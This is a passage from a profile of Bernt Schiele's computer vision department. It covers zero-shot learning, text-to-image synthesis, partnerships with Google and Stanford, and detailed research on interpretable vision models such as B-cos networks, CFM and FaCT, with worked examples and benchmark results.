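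Zeynep Akata, a postdoctoral researcher in the department, worked with Schiele on zero-shot learning, which means recognising a kind of object without having seen any labelled pictures of it. People can do this from a description. Somebody who has never seen a zebra can pick one out after hearing that it looks like a horse with black and white stripes. In a method that Akata, Schiele and colleagues published in 2015, a program scores how well an image x fits a class y:

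F(x, y) = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y)

Here θ(x) is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the image, and φ(y) is a list of numbers that describes the class, taken from its properties or from text about it. The matrix W connects the two. The program learns W from classes that it has pictures of, by adjusting W until the correct class scores higher than the others. It can then score a new class from the description φ(y) alone, and it picks the class with the highest score. The method has trouble telling apart two species of bird with nearly identical descriptions, because they get nearly identical scores.

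A year later Akata and Schiele worked in the opposite direction, from text to images, with Scott Reed, Honglak Lee and others at the University of Michigan. *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) used two neural networks trained against each other. A generator produces an image from a sentence and random numbers, and a discriminator learns to distinguish real images from generated ones. With this training alone, the generator could succeed by producing a convincing bird that didn't match the sentence. The researchers therefore also trained the discriminator to reject real photographs with the wrong captions, so that the generator had to match the text as well.

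The results were small pictures, 64 by 64 pixels, mainly of birds and flowers. Other techniques have since replaced this type of network for making images from text, but the paper was an early demonstration that a program could do it. It is third in the list of Schiele's works on the website Academic Influence, behind Cityscapes and the 2012 comparison of pedestrian detectors.

Akata's scoring method is closer to later vision-language models, which are neural networks trained on images paired with text so that they can connect the two. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, also turns an image and a piece of text into lists of numbers and measures how well they match. The main differences are that CLIP learns both lists together and trained on 400 million pairs from the internet, while the earlier work used a few thousand carefully described images.

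The department now also uses such models to examine benchmarks. *Unbiasing Through Textual Descriptions*, which Nina Shvetsova, Schiele and colleagues presented in 2025, deals with video tests that a program can pass without understanding the video. If every clip of swimming shows a pool, for example, recognising the pool in a single frame is enough. The researchers had a vision-language model describe the frames in words, checked which clips could be classified from parts of these descriptions alone, and removed those clips from the test.

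### Partnerships with Google and Stanford

In 2022 the institute and Google founded the Saarbrücken Research Center for Visual Computing, Interaction and Artificial Intelligence (VIA). It opened that November under Christian Theobalt, another director at the institute, who works on computer graphics and vision. According to the Max Planck Society's *A Center for Visual Computing and Artificial Intelligence*, Google provided the initial funding for four years, intending to extend it, and the institute added its own money. The partners carry out joint projects and agreed to publish the results openly.

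In February 2024, Schiele became co-director of VIA and head of a new research area on vision-language models, for which Google provided additional funding. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *New research area "Vision and Language Models (VLMs)"* (2024) lists the area's main subjects as zero-shot learning, generative AI, new ways to pre-train a model before it learns a particular task, and self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from data without human labels, for instance by predicting a hidden part of an image.

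The plans also include applying the models to three-dimensional data and developing security techniques for them, though the announcement did not specify which attacks or failures these techniques should prevent. Shahram Izadi, who headed Google's work on augmented reality, described the extended collaboration as a step forward for research in that area. Augmented reality lays computer images over the user's view of the world, as the MIT group's laboratory tours had done.

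In September 2026 the institute and Stanford University's School of Engineering announced a joint Max Planck Center for Visual and Multimodal Artificial Intelligence. According to the Max Planck Society's *Max Planck Stanford Centre established*, it will study the foundations of the next generation of AI systems. The Society and Stanford had set up an earlier centre for visual computing and communication in 2003. Hans-Peter Seidel, the institute's director for computer graphics, led it with two Stanford professors.

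### Service and honours

Computer scientists publish much of their most important work at conferences, so the people who organise paper selection have considerable influence. Schiele was programme co-chair of the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) in 2011 and of its European counterpart, ECCV, in 2014. In 2018 he was general co-chair of ECCV, responsible for the whole event. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Bernt Schiele (Professor)* also lists him as associate editor in chief of *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* and associate editor of the *International Journal of Computer Vision*, two of the main journals in the field.

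He is a fellow of ELLIS, a European network of researchers in machine learning, and directs one of its local units and one of its research programmes. He and Theobalt are also fellows of the Max Planck School of Biomedical AI, a joint programme of 24 institutions. The Leopoldina elected him a member in 2021.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) have both made Schiele a fellow, with the same citation, "For contributions to large-scale object recognition, human detection, and pose estimation". The bibliographic database CSAuthors dates the IEEE fellowship to 2017 and the ACM fellowship to 2021, while the Leopoldina gives 2016 and 2022. The citation covers work from both Darmstadt and Saarbrücken but does not mention wearable computing or the research on images and language.

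## Research on vision models that people can understand

If the photographs of one class often carry a watermark, a neural network can classify them correctly by recognising the watermark instead of the object, and a good benchmark score won't reveal this. In *B-cos Networks*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) found several neurons that responded mainly to watermarks in a network they had trained.

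People usually look for such errors with a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training for a network not designed to provide one. The explanation is often a heat map laid over the image, and it can look convincing without matching what the network computes. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, and some popular methods still produced almost the same map.

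A model is inherently interpretable if its own computation provides the explanation for its output. The implicit shape model from Darmstadt was partly interpretable in this sense, because the program could trace each detection back to the image patches that had voted for it. Such tracing is much harder in deep networks because they pass an image through dozens of layers.

### B-cos networks

Moritz Böhle researched understandable vision models in Schiele's department before moving to Kyutai in Paris. Böhle and Schiele's co-author Mario Fritz, of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, had already worked with Schiele in Darmstadt on finding daily routines in sensor data.

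They changed the basic unit of the network. An ordinary unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, written w·x, much like the filters in Schiele's thesis. A B-cos unit uses weights w of length one and computes

B-cos(x; w) = (w · x) · |cos(x, w)|^(B−1)

The cosine is 1 when x and w point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers choose B. Setting B = 1 gives an ordinary linear unit, and a larger B shrinks the output more when x and w point in different directions.

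Suppose the input is x = (3, 4), which has length 5, and B = 2. With weights w = (1, 0), a linear unit gives 3. The cosine of the angle between w and x is 3/5 = 0.6, so the B-cos unit gives 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. With w = (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction as x, both units give 5. Neither unit can give more than 5 for this input if its weights have length one.

A B-cos unit can produce its largest output only when its weights align with its input. Training raises the score of the correct class, so it turns the weights towards patterns typical of that class.

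For any one image, the cosine in each unit is just a fixed number, and the unit multiplies its input by fixed weights. In the example, the weights (1, 0) become 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0), and multiplying these by (3, 4) gives 1.8 again. The same is true of every layer. Because a series of linear maps multiplies out to a single one, the whole network reduces to

f(x) = W(x) · x,  where W(x) = W_L · … · W₂ · W₁

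and W₁ to W_L are the maps of the L layers for this image. The row of W(x) for "horse" holds a weight for every colour value of every pixel. Multiplying weights and values gives each pixel's contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the score for "horse". The row can also serve as a colour picture, which tends to look like the object.

Many ordinary networks also reduce to a linear map for each image, but the map is hard to interpret. It also leaves out the biases, which are constants the network adds during its calculations. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) found that in some small networks the biases made up most of the difference between the two highest-scoring classes. They therefore removed the biases from their convolutional networks. Their vision transformers, which split an image into patches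 and compare all the patches with one another, still add learned numbers that encode each patch's position, so the pixels alone do not account for the whole score.

#### What the tests showed

To test the explanations, the researchers arranged nine images of different classes in a 3-by-3 grid and asked for the evidence for one class at a time. The score is the share of positive evidence that falls on the image of that class. An explanation spread evenly over the grid would score 11%.

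In the 2023 tests, the explanations from a B-cos version of ResNet-50, a standard network, scored 90.2%. Integrated gradients, a common post-hoc method, scored about 27% on the ordinary ResNet-50 and about 58% on the B-cos version. The test only checks whether an explanation points to the right place. It also used images that the networks classified correctly and with high confidence, so it provides little evidence about explanations of mistakes.

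On ImageNet, a benchmark dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, three of the four networks in the 2022 paper lost between 1.1 and 1.9 percentage points of accuracy, and the fourth gained 0.6. The networks took up to 60% longer to train and run. In 2023, the smallest vision transformer lost 10.3 points, while the larger ones lost less than one point or gained slightly.

An exact explanation can still be hard to read. Some of the networks drew strong positive evidence for every class from the edges of the image, then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The explanations correctly highlighted the edges, but viewers could learn almost nothing about the object from them. Böhle and colleagues fixed this by changing the training targets so that pushing the wrong classes far below zero no longer improved the training score.

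#### Converting existing networks

Training a large network from scratch can cost millions of dollars, so few people would do it just to get better explanations. In *B-cosification* (2024), Arya, Rao and colleagues showed that an ordinary network is already close to a B-cos network with B = 1 and biases. They set B to 2 and the biases to zero, then trained the network a little further. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of five of their twelve networks.

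| Network | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 71.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, improved training | 80.9 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
| Vision transformer, smallest | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
| Vision transformer with convolutional layers, largest | 77.9 | 77.8 | 77.1 |

Five of the twelve converted networks were more accurate than their originals. The most accurate original, the improved ResNet-50, lost the most accuracy in conversion, 3.6 points, so the claim that interpretability doesn't reduce accuracy holds only for some networks. Converted networks usually reached the accuracy of a B-cos network trained from scratch much sooner, up to nine times as fast, though two of the transformers never reached it.

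In a trial with ResNet-18, removing the biases raised the grid score from 47.2% to 87.6%, with nearly the same accuracy.

Arya and colleagues also converted a version of the vision-language model CLIP. *B-cos LM* (2025) applied the idea to language models, and its explanations identified the words behind a decision more reliably than post-hoc methods did. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) extended it to graph neural networks, with a modest loss of accuracy.

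### Discovering and naming concepts

A B-cos explanation shows which pixels mattered but not what the network recognised in them. A wheel could be highlighted because it is round, because it is black or because it is a wheel. Schiele's department therefore began to look for concepts, which are properties that people can name and that a network represents internally.

Earlier methods often started from a list of concepts and trained the network to use them, which works only if the list contains what the network needs. In *Discover-then-Name* (2024), Sukrut Rao, Böhle, Schiele and a co-author instead found the concepts first and named them afterwards. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to turn CLIP's description of an image into a long list of concept strengths, nearly all zero, and then rebuild the description from that list. Since only a few concepts can be active at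 once, each one has to be useful for many images.

The second layer stores a vector dᵢ for each concept i. Since CLIP can match such vectors with text, the program names the concept by searching a vocabulary for the word v whose text vector T(v) points most nearly the same way:

name of concept i = the word v with the largest cos(dᵢ, T(v))

The concepts ranged from colours such as "maroon" to scenes such as "conversation". A simple classifier could use the strengths of these concepts, and its weights showed how much each one counted. But the method described the image as a whole, so it could detect a wheel without showing where it was.

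### The 2026 concept model

*CFM* (2026) addressed this with the Language-aligned Concept Foundation Model for Vision. Kai Wittenmayer, a doctoral student, wrote the paper with Rao, Amin Parchami-Araghi, Schiele and Jonas Fischer, who leads the institute's Explainable Machine Learning group. They presented it at a major conference in September 2026.

CFM starts with CLIP's descriptions of 196 small patches of the image. These are noisy, so CFM averages each one with those of similar patches. It measures similarity with features from DINO, a network trained on unlabeled images. A sparse autoencoder with 8,192 concepts then describes each patch with about 12 of them on average. The strengths of a concept across the patches directly form a heat map of where it occurs.

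The researchers wanted both general and specific concepts, so they trained the autoencoder in nested groups. The first group, with about 65 concepts, has to rebuild the patch descriptions as well as it can alone. Each larger group includes the previous one and adds detail.

The program works out how concepts are related by checking which ones occur in the same patches. Suppose "wheel" is active in four patches with strengths 4, 3, 1 and 2, and "car" is active in the first three. Those three patches account for 8 of the total strength of 10 for "wheel", or 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.75, so "car" becomes a parent of "wheel". Comparing whole images instead of patches would also link "cow" to "field", because cows often stand in fields.

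The parents are also useful for naming. A specific concept stores only what its parents leave out, so its vector can be misleading on its own. The program named one concept "Inspiron", a brand of laptop. After the researchers added the vector of its parent, "potatoes", the name became "baked potato".

#### Accuracy and user studies

A classifier using CFM's concepts was correct on 78.9% of ImageNet images, compared with 79.5% for *Discover-then-Name* and 80.2% for a classifier working directly on CLIP's output. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, the CFM classifier was slightly more accurate than both, at 55.4%.

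CFM can also label every pixel without training on labelled pixels, by comparing its descriptions of image patches with the names of the classes. Making the model explainable only slightly lowered its accuracy here. Its average intersection over union on eight benchmarks was 41.3%, against 41.4% for the same kind of model without concepts. The underlying method is still far behind networks trained for street scenes. On Cityscapes, CFM scored 38.5%, less than half the score of ResNet-38 from 2016, which had trained on the Cityscapes labels.

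In a user study, participants saw the images and regions that activated each concept most strongly, and rated more than half of the concepts as mostly or completely consistent. To check the concept names, the researchers had a language model judge whether each image contained the ten concepts that CFM reported for it. CFM beat randomly drawn concepts by 42.8 percentage points, about twice the margin of *Discover-then-Name*.

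The evidence for the parent-child relations is weaker. Another language model examined 1,000 pairs and assigned a clear direction to 376 of them. That direction matched CFM's in 300 cases, which gives the reported accuracy of 80%. The model labelled the other 624 pairs as having an inconsistent concept or no clear direction. People in the user study rated most pairs as mostly or fully related, but they did not judge the direction.

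Users can also switch concepts off. When CFM supplied the images to a caption-writing model, switching off "cake" removed the cake from a caption and kept the drink. In a larger test, switching off the train concept removed trains from 76.9% of the captions that had mentioned them, while a simpler method using only the word "train" removed them from 6.2%. For forks, the simpler method had a removal rate of 61.9%, compared with 24% for CFM. On average, CFM's removal rate was five points higher.

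### Can a readable explanation mislead?

Concepts can be tidy and well named yet have little to do with how a network reaches its answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats faithfulness to the network's computation as the one essential requirement for an explanation. Many concept methods can be criticized as unfaithful because they extract concepts from a trained network that does not use them, then estimate how much each would have mattered.

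*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) puts the sparse autoencoder inside a B-cos network. The later layers receive only what the autoencoder rebuilds from its concepts, so no information can bypass the concepts. Each class's score is the sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's strength is the sum of the pixels' contributions. For one picture of a school bus, the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the score.

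The researchers tested this by deleting concepts, starting with the one that had contributed most. If the contributions are right, the score should fall quickly. It fell much faster than when they used rankings from earlier methods. In one layer, deleting a few concepts ruined the accuracy because the network used them for every decision. Their ranking still beat the others when the researchers left these concepts in place. FaCT lost less than 3 points of accuracy on ImageNet compared with the original B-cos networks.

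Contributions that add up exactly to a network's output do not show how that output would change if the image changed, so deletion tests are still needed. *SIC* (2025) notes that the linear map of a B-cos network differs between inputs. In the earlier example, w = (0.6, 0.8) gave an output of 5, with 1.8 from the first number and 3.2 from the second. Setting the second number to zero removes its 3.2 but also lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.6, so the output is 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08 rather than 1.8.

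CFM shows exactly how concepts lead to a class or a pixel label, but unlike FaCT, it does not show how pixels give rise to those concepts, because an ordinary CLIP model computes the patch descriptions. The department had already converted a CLIP model to B-cos form in 2024, but CFM does not use it. CFM's concepts also capture only about 73% of the variation in the patch descriptions. The rest does not affect CFM's answers but may affect CLIP's, so an explanation from CFM is not a full explanation of CLIP.

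The labels given to concepts can also mislead. Wittenmayer and colleagues found concepts for shapes or textures that have no common name, which the program had labelled as similar-looking objects, such as "pigs knuckles". A user who trusted such a label would draw the wrong conclusion from an otherwise sound explanation.

It is also hard to measure whether people understand an explanation. In the user study for FaCT, 38 volunteers rated its concepts as far easier to interpret than the ordinary channels of a B-cos network. But a high rating may only show that people feel they understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) asked people to point to or describe what features represented, and found that they were most confident about DINOv2, a successor to DINO, although it ranked among the least interpretable models. FaCT's automatic measure of concept consistency relies on DINOv2, but Parchami-Araghi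 and colleagues found that the measure agreed well with their volunteers' ratings.

Wittenmayer and colleagues also asked participants to name concepts in their own words. The answers were clearly closer in meaning to CFM's names than to randomly chosen ones. This is better evidence than a rating, but random names are easy to beat.

Other measures have problems too. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that the standard scores for sparse autoencoders in vision don't correlate with each other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) showed that three ways of measuring faithfulness can rank the same explanations differently. The group's results therefore depend partly on which tests it chose. Wittenmayer and colleagues used several tests and acknowledged that most existing ones do not directly suit concepts learned without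 labels.

### Public statements

Schiele has explained the purpose of this research mainly in co-written papers. In the 2022 paper, he, Böhle and Fritz called interpretable deep learning essential for building trust in neural networks' decisions, especially where safety is at stake. The 2026 paper adds that explanations can help users find out why a model failed and steer it away from harmful outputs.

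In the institute's press release on CFM, *When AI reveals what it sees* (idw, 2026), Fischer said that people need to know what a decision is based on to check "whether it is correct for the right reasons". Schiele's department plans security research on vision-language models, but he has no known public statements on the wider risks of AI or its regulation.
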